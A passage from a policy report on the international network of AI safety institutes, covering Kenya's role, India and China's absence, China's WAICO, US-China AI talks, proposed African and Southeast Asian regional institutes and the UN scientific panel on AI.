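Whether "extractive" describes Kenya's part in the agent exercise is less clear. Kenya wrote original tasks, analysed the results and shared authorship of the report. It had four credited contributors, one more than Japan. The same four were credited in the language exercise, so Kenya had at least a small, stable team, whether or not it had an institute. But Kenya did not decide how to score its own tasks, and the judges were particularly unreliable in its language.

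Adan and colleagues also found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the tests. This matters less for the language exercise, because the prompts, the software and both models are publicly available, so Kenya could repeat it if it had the staff and rented the computers. The agent exercise is harder to repeat, because the members did not name the models, and one of the two models tested for fraud and leaks was closed.

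To give participants more control, Adan and colleagues recommend that each get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. Kenya, for example, could then run the next set of fraud tests itself.

### Who wrote the essays of 2026

Since the agent exercise, the members' joint publications have mostly been advice. The members share credit for the guidance of July 2026, but individual institutes wrote the four companion essays, on questions the members had left open in February.

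UK AISI lists the Canadian and French essays and a third, by Singapore, on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. ISED, the ministry that houses Canada's institute, adds the fourth, by the EU AI Office's Safety Unit, and refers readers to it for which risks and opportunities to test for.

The Canadian essay recommends giving a confidence interval, or margin of error, with almost every result. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a likely range of 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. Such ranges would have helped readers of the joint tests compare results across languages.

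As far as the records show, Canada wrote its essay without running a model in any of the joint tests. Kenya could do the same, and testing in different languages would be an obvious subject. None of the four essays is mainly about it, and Kenya's annotators have twice documented how models and their automated judges fail in Kiswahili.

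## India and China, the two largest countries outside the Network

India and China together have about 2.9 billion people, more than a third of the world's population. If both joined the Network, its share of that population would rise from 14 per cent to almost half. Neither the Network's members nor the two governments appear to have publicly explained why India and China have not joined.

India and China seem to face very different obstacles to joining the Network. India has an institute, works with several members on AI, and in February 2026 hosted the summit where the members planned to meet. China has a body that presents itself abroad as an AI safety institute, but the United States takes part in the Network partly to "counter authoritarian influence". In July 2026 China also founded its own international AI organisation, which Kenya joined and India did not.

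### India's institute

India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025, four months after the United States published the list of the Network's members. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) groups it with the Canadian and French institutes because all three governments spread the work over existing organisations instead of building a new one. The paper also notes that neither India nor France mentioned the risk of losing control of advanced AI when they launched their institutes. Such catastrophic risks had motivated the earliest institutes.

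Indian officials talk more about languages. Abhishek Singh, a senior official in the government's IndiaAI Mission, said in February 2026 that developers mostly test their models in English, while India has 22 official languages (transcript in Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). He thought expertise in this kind of testing was limited, and said it could be found at Microsoft Research, UK AISI, the OECD and a centre at the engineering university IIT Madras. He did not name India's own institute, though the Madras centre may well be part of it.

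It is unclear what the institute has published or how large its budget is, and it is not known to have evaluated a frontier model. According to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, in India's World, the government set aside 20 billion rupees (a little over $200 million) for AI in the year to March 2026 but spent 3.79 billion, or 19 per cent. The unspent money would have funded an institute for well over a decade at $10 million a year, the figure CSIS gives as typical. If the institute is short of money, the cause is probably slow spending rather than a small AI budget.

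### How India came to be outside

India attended the Seoul summit of May 2024 but was not among the ten countries that agreed with the EU to form a network (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). No public record shows whether the founders ever invited India, whether India applied or declined, or whether its officials attend the Network's meetings as guests.

Timing explains only a little. India had no institute when the United States published its list, but neither did Kenya or Australia.

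Distrust seems an unlikely explanation for India's absence. India belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that the G7 started. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* (Lele and Pradhan, 2026) describes the forum as a group of like-minded democracies, which is close to how the US government described the Network. At the New Delhi summit, India set up a network of institutions that use AI in science with Singapore and Canada, two members of the Network, according to MDDI's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). India has also joined Britain and Singapore in HealthAI's international group of regulators that oversee AI in healthcare.

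India may prefer other forums. Its government spent 2025 preparing a global summit, and Lele and Pradhan, who write for an Indian defence research institute, wanted that summit to produce voluntary mechanisms that would work in India and serve its strategic interests. A small group led by the United States and Britain offers less of this. However, no Indian official is known to have given this as a reason, and the Network's guidance is also voluntary.

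Some Indian commentators want the government to join. StudyIQ's *India's voice must resonate in global AI conversations*, an exam-preparation summary of a newspaper editorial, warns that India could lose influence over global AI regulations by staying out. This overstates the Network's role, since it makes no regulations, but the worry is more reasonable when applied to testing methods. A regulator that needs a test quickly will probably borrow an existing one, and ten governments, not including India's, have been writing the advice on how to run such tests.

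### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, continued the series that began at Bletchley Park, according to South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026). India was the first country in the Global South to host one of these summits.

UK AISI had announced that the Network's members would meet there to compare lessons, try out their approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities for the next phase. It is unclear what they decided or whether their hosts took part. The meeting may have influenced the best-practice guidance that the members finished five months later.

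The summit's main text was the New Delhi Declaration. New Kerala's *91 Nations Unite Under New Delhi AI Declaration as 3 More Join* reports that 91 countries had signed it by 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala added their names. The declaration is voluntary and has seven pillars, or "chakras". Governments agreed to widen access to AI, make it secure and build infrastructure that uses less energy, and they set up a Global AI Impact Commons. Nine times as many countries signed the declaration as belong to the Network, but a text that 91 governments can sign within days is unlikely to commit any of them to much.

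A second agreement, the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, is more relevant to testing. According to Singh, the companies that joined promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks in more languages. India got these promises from the developers without going through the Network. It now needs people who can check whether the companies keep them.

Singh presented the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI as one way to do that. Research centres and civil society groups launched it on the last day of the summit. The founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, the IIT Madras centre, the Global Center on AI Governance and ITS Rio in Brazil. They plan five projects in the first year, on multilingual benchmarks, harms to women, government purchasing, evaluation methods and AI tools for health workers.

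Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, said that many countries in the Global South were unlikely to have their own institutes soon. She thought local organisations could do some of an institute's work because they operate where people use the systems and notice problems that a laboratory would miss. This is plausible for a health chatbot, but less so for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, where evaluators need access to unreleased models and a civil society group has even less leverage over a developer than a small government does.

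Philip Thigo, Kenya's envoy, called the new network "timely but also late" and said Kenya was the only country from the Global South among the AI safety institutes, though Singapore arguably counts too. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre in Madras, worried that groups in Africa, in China and around the UN were all launching AI safety networks at about the same time, and he wanted them to coordinate rather than compete.

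### China's equivalent of an institute

When the Network first met in November 2024, China had not designated a national institute. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* called it "conspicuously absent". China did have government-linked bodies doing similar work, which IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* surveyed. Singer and colleagues describe several groups in Beijing and Shanghai that seemed to be competing to become the official institute, some with websites already up.

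The outcome was a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which first appeared in public at a side event of the Paris summit in February 2025. It brings together universities, state-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry, and is centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing, where it has its address. Its best-known figures include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the government on AI policy. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, promotes it publicly.

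Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA does not test models itself. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its main job was to speak for China abroad. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* quotes CnAISDA describing itself as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes around the world. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

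CnAISDA's relationship with the state is also unclear. Fu said that the government had supported its creation, but nobody has said publicly which ministry. CnAISDA might still not count as an institute under Araujo and colleagues' strict test of government involvement.

Some members of CnAISDA do test models:

- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research body;
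- Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

Their tests range from checking if a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals, which Western institutes also test, to checking if its answers damage China's national image. Singer and colleagues thought the quality of this work was sometimes hard to judge. Zeng Yi, a scientist who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI, runs a separate institute for the city of Beijing that also appears to evaluate models.

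Anyone looking for a Chinese partner in a joint test would therefore do better to approach these laboratories than CnAISDA, although CnAISDA would be the body to attend meetings.

### Why China is outside

No government has given an official reason for China's absence. It is not publicly known whether CnAISDA has asked to join.

China's preference for the United Nations partly explains why it is outside the Network. Its diplomats usually want AI rules to come from a body in which every state takes part, and the Network is not one. But CnAISDA is presumably not meant to avoid foreign institutes. Its main purpose is to talk to them, and its launch document proposed combining work through the UN with work among AI safety institutes.

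American opposition probably matters more. The Network usually works by consensus, so the United States could very likely block China on its own. Singer and colleagues found little interest in Washington in dealing with CnAISDA, partly because officials feared that technical cooperation would help China improve technology with military uses. Members of Congress had proposed restricting joint AI research with China. The US government has also put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. Working with BAAI could therefore cause the American institute legal as well as political problems.

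Other members have been more willing to work with China. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and UK AISI has contacted Chinese organisations. France hosted the summit where CnAISDA appeared, and an official list of side events called CnAISDA "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina. Bilateral contact gives members some of the benefit of Chinese participation without holding a membership vote they might lose.

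### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China has built its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Until that day, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries joined soon afterwards.

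SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists all 37 WAICO countries: sixteen in Asia (including Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Only Brunei, Oman and Russia are high-income by the World Bank's classification. WAICO's makeup is thus nearly the opposite of the Network's, and Kenya is the only country in both.

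| | The Network | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2024 | Agreement signed in July 2026; not yet fully operating in November |
| Members | 10 | 38 by November 2026 |
| High-income members | 9 of 10 | 3 of the first 37 |
| How to join | No published rules | Open to any state |
| Observers | Depends on the host of each meeting | The Council may admit states and international organisations |
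| Main work | Methods for testing AI models | Training, technical standards, open-source AI |
| China | No | Yes |
| India | No | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes |

SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European bodies, cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's population. That seems too high, since current population estimates add up to about 40 per cent. China accounts for more than two fifths of the members' combined population. Even 40 per cent is almost three times the Network's share.

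China is deliberately appealing to poorer countries. At the launch President Xi Jinping said China was answering "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai that every nation needed a seat at the table. Ethiopia's technology ministry saw its decision to join as a sign of its commitment to AI and to international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, so it is a good source for what China offers but a weak one for how members feel about it.

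Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all the places went to WAICO's other members, each country would get fewer than 30 a year. That is few for a country the size of Indonesia, but an established AI safety institute has only about 30 staff.

A report from Fudan University in Shanghai argues for this approach, saying that inclusive governance depends on "capability provision", not on "seats at the table". Kenya's experience in the Network partly supports this, because Kenya has a seat but no record of running a model in a joint test. Yet WAICO doesn't seem to offer the capability to test models for dangerous abilities either. The functions listed in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) are harmonising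 technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

SESEC doubts that WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism, because most of its members have little technical capacity and may end up adopting Chinese standards by default. India's World quoted Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describing China's openness as openness to "the diffusion of Chinese capabilities". It is reasonable to suspect the United States of the same aim. At the New Delhi summit, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the US government wanted the world to use American chips and models.

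WAICO is still largely a plan. In November 2026, China became the first of the 38 founding members to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

India sent officials to the Shanghai conference but did not sign. Of the four founding members of BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India and China), only India stayed out of WAICO. The magazine India's World attributes this to concern about Chinese influence over critical technology and to poor relations between the two countries. Staying out may get harder, because China hopes to expand WAICO through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and India belongs to both.

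### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States keeps China at a distance in the Network but talks to it directly. The two governments first held AI talks in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, and agreed to hold more at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The same argument would apply to Network meetings, though China would also learn about the other members.

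Chinese and US officials next discussed AI in September, during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month in Washington, the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They scheduled the next discussion for November.

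Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said either side should be able to send a prompt warning about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments had not said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear how serious an incident has to be to warrant a warning. A warning about a model that has escaped its developer's control is of little use if it reaches an official who can't judge it. The American institute has people who could, but China would have to call on one of CnAISDA's member laboratories or on the developer itself.

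So far the talks overlap little with the Network's work on measurement, but that could change. Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin opinion piece, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If the two governments agreed on such requirements, they would probably need to agree on tests as well, and the other nine members of the Network would not take part. Thigo's remark in New Delhi that "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies" describes this situation better than it describes the Network.

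### People, languages and developers left out

The Network's joint tests covered languages spoken in both countries (Mandarin, Cantonese, Telugu and Hindi), but no Indian or Chinese institute took part. In the language exercise, a single annotator graded all the Telugu answers.

Translation alone does not solve this. At the New Delhi session, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example that in some African languages, the phrase for a woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. An Indian institute could look for similar failures in 22 official languages, using more than one annotator for each.

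Most of the missing developers are Chinese. The models that members have named in their joint tests came from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral. India's World reports that customers of the marketplace OpenRouter used 25 trillion tokens on Chinese models in the last week of June 2026, 78 per cent more than on American ones. OpenRouter's figures cover only part of the world's AI use and exclude purchases made directly from American developers. Still, Indian companies are among those turning to Chinese models to save money. Some start building a product on an American model and then switch.

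Members don't need China's permission to test most of these Chinese models, because developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish the weights. But the Network lacks the developers' cooperation, which would give it early versions of models, records of incidents, and a way to report a dangerous finding to someone who will act on it. Without early versions, testers can find serious flaws only after the weights are public, when it is too late to stop the release.

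### What membership would mean for trust and security

Chinese membership would be risky where the Network's work could help an attacker, such as methods for getting the most out of a model in a cyber test. The members could keep this material out of meetings with China, as they probably already do with Kenya, and discuss statistics, reporting and languages instead.

The Network's members might find it harder to agree on what counts as harm if China joined. If a Chinese evaluator marked an answer unsafe because it embarrassed the government, Britain or Canada would reject that use of the word. The members could still test whether AI models help with chemical weapons, but they would have to leave political speech out of their tests.

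India raises fewer of these problems. It is a democracy that already cooperates with several members. But it is not an American treaty ally, and like Kenya it would probably see less information than the Five Eyes countries do.

India worries about losing access to technology. In June 2026, the US government briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until the company added safeguards. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation warned that a foreign supplier, American or Chinese, could cut India off "overnight". Joining the Network would not protect India from this, because members have not promised one another access to any model.

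## Plans for regional institutes in Africa and Southeast Asia

Countries that cannot staff their own AI safety institutes could share one. African researchers have proposed this in at least three forms since May 2025, but no government or donor appears to have promised money for an African institute. Southeast Asian governments agreed in October 2025 to create a regional AI safety network with an office in Kuala Lumpur. Officials were still promising its formal launch in July 2026, and nobody seems to have confirmed one since.

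### The case for pooling

If each of the 55 members of the African Union (AU) set up its own institute, with a typical budget of $10 million a year and a staff of 20, the total would be $550 million a year and 1,100 people. A single shared institute with the same budget would cost each member about $180,000 a year, split equally. A similar institute shared by the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would cost each of them about $900,000 a year.

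Languages also cross borders, so a test in Hausa is as useful in Niger as in Nigeria. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. That model is long out of date, but the Network's members found in 2025 that jailbreaks still worked unusually well in Kiswahili.

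Countries that share an institute save less on language work than on everything else. They need only one laboratory, one set of testing software and one team to negotiate with developers, but they still need separate human readers for each language, because the automatic judges in the joint tests were too unreliable to use alone.

Running the 699 prompts from the Network's language exercise in 25 languages would produce 17,475 answers per model. At two minutes an answer, checking them would take about 580 hours, or fifteen weeks of full-time work for one person. That is manageable, but finding qualified readers for 25 languages, ideally more than one for each, is harder.

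A shared institute could also speak for its members abroad, as the EU AI Office does for 27 countries. But much of that office's influence comes from a law that lets it fine companies, and neither the AU nor ASEAN has a comparable law. An African or Southeast Asian institute would have to ask developers for access to their models, as the British institute does, but it would have far less money. It could still offer developers one set of tests for a very large market, which some might prefer to dealing with each government separately.

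### How many African states work on AI safety

The most detailed African plan comes from 25 researchers led by Samuel Segun. Their paper, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), reports that only 11 of the 41 African countries measured (26.8 per cent) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, a survey of 138 countries by the centre where Segun works. Its researchers looked in each country for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks such as policy documents, government actions, and work by non-state actors such as universities and charities. A country needed only one kind to count among the eleven. The researchers found none in the other 30, and Africa had the lowest average score of any region on this topic.

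This standard is low, because a country could meet it through a charity's project even if its government had done nothing. Kenya was the only African country with all three kinds of evidence. Part of that evidence was a government plan that called for a future AI strategy to make systems safe, which is less than the term "concrete activity" suggests.

The figure is also old, because the researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, the month when Britain and the United States announced the first institutes. They therefore missed South Africa's 2024 draft framework and everything Kenya has done since joining the Network. Their sample also left out fourteen AU members. The percentage gives a reasonable idea of how little interest African governments had in AI safety before the Network existed, but it is unreliable for 2026.

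Progress since then has been uneven. South Africa has one of the continent's largest economies, but its redrafted national AI policy will reach the cabinet only by March 2027, months later than the government promised (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). The public can comment only after that.

Segun and his co-authors did find laws and teams that an institute could build on. Of Africa's 54 countries, 36 had data protection laws and 39 had laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. Several had teams that respond to computer security incidents, although none of these hosted an AI safety institute. A government could start cheaply by adding a few AI testers to such a team, much as Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre.

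### The five-point plan

Segun and colleagues propose five measures for the continent:

- AI policy based on human rights, with the most vulnerable people protected first;
- an African AI safety institute;
- public education about AI, through free online courses, school curricula and media campaigns;
- an early warning system for AI-driven threats, with benchmarks for at least 25 African languages;
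- a yearly AU forum on AI safety and security, with a mandate of at least ten years.

The institute would test models developed in Africa, study the risks in the region and propose policies. It would also set up local teams to work on particular problems, such as misinformation, and represent African priorities in international discussions. The plan does not specify a budget, staff numbers or a host country.

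Most of the advanced models that Africans use come from abroad, so testing local ones would cover only a small part of the problem. Under the plan, the institute should "work to secure access to advanced compute" for frontier models, because African groups lack the computers for complex automated tests. Less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers are in Africa.

That shortage is a much bigger obstacle to training a model than to testing one. An institute can send questions to a company's model over the internet, or rent a machine for a few days to run an open-weight one. Long tests of agents, which the Network's members repeat many times, cost more. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent, however many computers the institute has.

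The language benchmarks would measure how accurately and fairly the early warning system works in each language. The system would scan social media, messaging and radio for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, including in languages such as Kiswahili and Oromo that platforms monitor poorly. Evaluating a model, for example by testing whether a chatbot helps a fraudster in Oromo, would need different questions, although the same speakers could help write both sets.

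A system that scans messages could also help a government find its critics. Segun and colleagues are aware of this kind of danger, and recount how Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems to delete users' posts. Yet they want the authorities to receive the warnings along with journalists and communities, and they don't say who would control the system. I would be more comfortable with the benchmarks than with the scanner, and an institute could build the benchmarks alone.

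### Where an African institute could sit

Wiaterek and colleagues proposed a task force under the Africa AI Council, which a summit in Kigali endorsed in April 2025. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the Council and runs its secretariat with partners including the Kenyan company Qhala and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

Under the proposal, the Council would first convene a temporary working group of African experts, who could agree on a regional position and represent the Council abroad. It would then set up a permanent task force to check whether models used in Africa meet safety standards and to supply governments with research. The task force could build on existing groups such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute. As countries developed their own testing units, the task force would gradually become a forum where they exchanged results.

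Orembo would put a regional institute under the African Union instead. It would focus on how imported systems behave in African languages and public services, and would work closely with civil society groups, which often hear about harms before officials do. It could build on existing AU policies, including the Data Policy Framework and the 2024 Continental AI Strategy.

The Council could probably move faster than the AU as host, but it had published little about its agenda when Wiaterek and her co-authors wrote. They expected it to promote the AI industry and avoid heavy regulation, so a safety task force might have little influence there. The AU includes every African state and has a clearer political mandate, but it needs many more governments to agree.

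These proposals are less independent than they look, because Wiaterek and Abungu also co-wrote the paper with Segun, and another co-author works at Research ICT Africa, as Orembo does. Their agreement shows that a fairly small group of specialists favours pooling, but it gives little indication of whether governments would pay for it.

The AU has taken some first steps, though none of them creates a laboratory. Its strategy calls for technical safety standards and a yearly conference on AI safety and security, similar to the forum in the five-point plan. It has also appointed an advisory group on how AI affects peace, security and governance.

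### The Eswatini centre

The closest thing to a new African testing body is the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane, the capital of Eswatini, a southern African kingdom of just over a million people. The Eswatini Standards Authority and AICE Africa launched the centre on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The authority provides leadership and expertise in standards, while AICE Africa contributes AI expertise, training and technical work.

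The founders want to reduce Africa's dependence on outside assessments of AI, as Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* also reports. But they have disclosed no budget or staff numbers, and neither the AU nor any other government appears to have given the centre a mandate.

It will start with the standards authority's own operations. Its main early project is EswasaOne, an AI platform that will bring together information on standards, certification and inspections. Training for auditors and regulators, services for industry, and regional cooperation will come later.

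The testing laboratory, still only a proposal, would assess AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. The centre plans to use ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, and ISO/IEC 23894, which covers managing AI risks. These standards are useful for checking whether a bank or ministry has sensible procedures, but not for finding out whether a model can plan a cyberattack or gives bad medical advice in siSwati.

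The partners will also explore certifying AI systems, but only once they have validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The centre's independence would be in question if it had to certify systems that AICE Africa had helped to build. The partners plan a summit in Mbabane in July 2027, which should show whether other countries want to take part.

### The ASEAN AI safety network

Southeast Asian governments have gone further, at least in their formal commitments. On 26 October 2025, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or ASEAN AI SAFE. The declaration opens by describing a shared interest in "unlocking the significant potential" of AI while reducing its risks (ASEAN, 2025).

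Participation in the ASEAN AI Safety Network is voluntary and creates no binding obligations. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping governments develop safeguards. The declaration left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it, and nobody has published a budget.

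Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network and will host its secretariat. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) describes the network as a priority of Malaysia's year as ASEAN chair. The network should work with industry and other outside partners, including the governments and organisations that ASEAN calls its Dialogue Partners, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025).

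The launch date has slipped. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, said he expected the network to be formally established by early 2026 (*Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, 2025). In October, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave a similar date for the headquarters (The Star, *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL*, 2025).

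In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration, and Gobind confirmed that the network would be based in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia* reported that he described the network's work as capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards. Six months later, Kao (2026) was still promising its formal establishment "within this year" in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*.

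Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* lists ten countries: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. The network may have eleven members, because ASEAN admitted Timor-Leste as a full member at the summit where it adopted the declaration (ASEAN, 2025). Only Brunei and Singapore are high-income countries.

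Singapore is the only country in both this network and the international one. Its institute has taken part in the joint tests and has the region's most experienced evaluators, so it could train testers from neighbouring countries and pass on their results to the Network. But no published document gives it that job, and Malaysia, which is leading the project and will host the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, has no seat in the Network.

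Outside powers are already interested. On 16 November 2026, Malaysia called for ASEAN and China to work more closely on AI governance and safeguards (The Star, *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails*, 2026). The next day Japan, a member of the Network, announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security (EconoTimes, *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit*, 2026). A joint text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications commits both sides to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI with meaningful human oversight. Japan's institute could give the new secretariat technical help, but neither side has announced a joint test.

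### How the two regions compare

| | Proposed African institute | Eswatini centre | ASEAN AI SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal | Launched in October 2026 | Declaration in October 2025; no confirmed launch |
| Money | None announced | Undisclosed | No published budget |
| Host | Undecided | Eswatini Standards Authority | Malaysia |
| Mandate | Testing, research, policy and a voice abroad | Standards and training; testing and certification possible later | Voluntary cooperation, research and capacity building |
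| Staff | None | Undisclosed | Secretariat planned; numbers undisclosed |
| Link to the Network | Kenya's seat, but no formal role | None known | Singapore belongs to both |

ASEAN has a political agreement and a host, which the African proposals lack, but the African plans are more ambitious about testing. Testing would be one of the main jobs of the institute that Segun and his co-authors describe, whereas a voluntary network of officials could spend years exchanging guidelines without ever running a model.

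Neither region has a formal link to the Network. Wiaterek and her co-authors described Africa as excluded from it, although Kenya was already a member. They evidently did not think one country's membership represented the continent.

The EU's seat is a precedent for admitting other regional bodies, and France's separate seat shows that a country can keep its own seat alongside its region's. If ASEAN joined, the Network would cover about 22 per cent of the world's people, up from 14. If the African Union joined instead, it would cover about a third. But the ASEAN secretariat, unlike the European Commission, could not commit its member states to anything.

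### Slow decisions, uneven members and donors' money

Regional organisations often take a long time to agree. ASEAN's delay is one example, and the AU has five times as many members. Results from AI tests go out of date within months, so a shared institute could easily finish testing a model after most people had stopped using it.

Wiaterek and colleagues think that countries acting alone would take even longer. Recommendations for building national AI governance in Africa set timelines of at least 12 months and sometimes more than 24, while a working group of existing experts could start at once. This is plausible for the working group, which needs little more than members and some travel money, but less convincing for a permanent body. By November 2026 ASEAN had spent more than a year getting from a signed declaration to a secretariat, so working together had saved its members little time.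 Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing once on a budget and a broad mandate, then letting the staff choose which models to test.

Differences in expertise among member countries cause another problem. Singapore has an experienced institute, while some of its neighbours have few people who could use its results. In Africa, the countries with the most specialists might end up choosing the tests and languages, and other African countries would then have the same complaint that many Africans have about the Network.

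The Southeast Asian plan would keep participation voluntary, so each country can move at its own pace. That eases the burden on weaker members, but it also means no government has to contribute staff or act on a bad test result. The African task force would instead help countries build their own units. This is the better approach if the funding lasts, because a country with two or three trained testers can question the shared institute's choices.

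Governments may also disagree about what to test. An institute that answers to its member states would find it awkward to examine their police facial-recognition systems or automated welfare payments. Involving civil society, as Orembo wants, would help, especially if outside groups could propose tests and publish the findings themselves.

The proposals deal least well with the objection about funding. The AU already depends on foreign partners for much of its budget, and a donor that paid for an AI institute could influence which risks it studied. The five-point plan calls for a "well-resourced" institute without identifying who would pay for it. One co-author works for Canada's International Development Research Centre, a public body that funds research in developing countries, so foreign funding is a realistic possibility.

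John Kamara, the head of AICE Africa, argues that Africa cannot be sovereign in AI until its own institutions can assess and manage the technology they use, allAfrica reports. Foreign grants are compatible with such sovereignty if they come from several sources, run for years and leave the institute free to publish. Adan and colleagues rated Uganda's Sunbird AI as highly independent even though an American foundation had paid for its computing.

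Membership fees would make an institute more secure. Almost any government could afford an equal share of $180,000 a year, but a voluntary fee is easy to stop paying. Members could cover part of the fee by lending translators and annotators for their own languages. A foreign laboratory would find these skills the hardest to supply, and an institute could start using them before it had a building.

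## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI, open to all states

Most countries outside the Network have no regional institute, but nearly all belong to the United Nations (UN). In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who review research and report on it every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting that any member state can attend. Unlike the Network, the UN bodies give every country a way to take part, but they do not test models.

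### How the UN chose the panel

The Assembly created the two bodies by consensus, but the United States later objected to the panel and the choice of experts. Guterres put the number of candidates at more than 2,600 in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed them. Guterres then recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them all to three-year terms in a single vote on 12 February 2026.

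The General Assembly appointed the panel by a vote of 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also said the US government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, the Inquirer reported.

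No other member of the Network voted against the panel. Australia, Canada and South Korea joined an EU statement welcoming it. Britain asked the experts to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Seats by region and income

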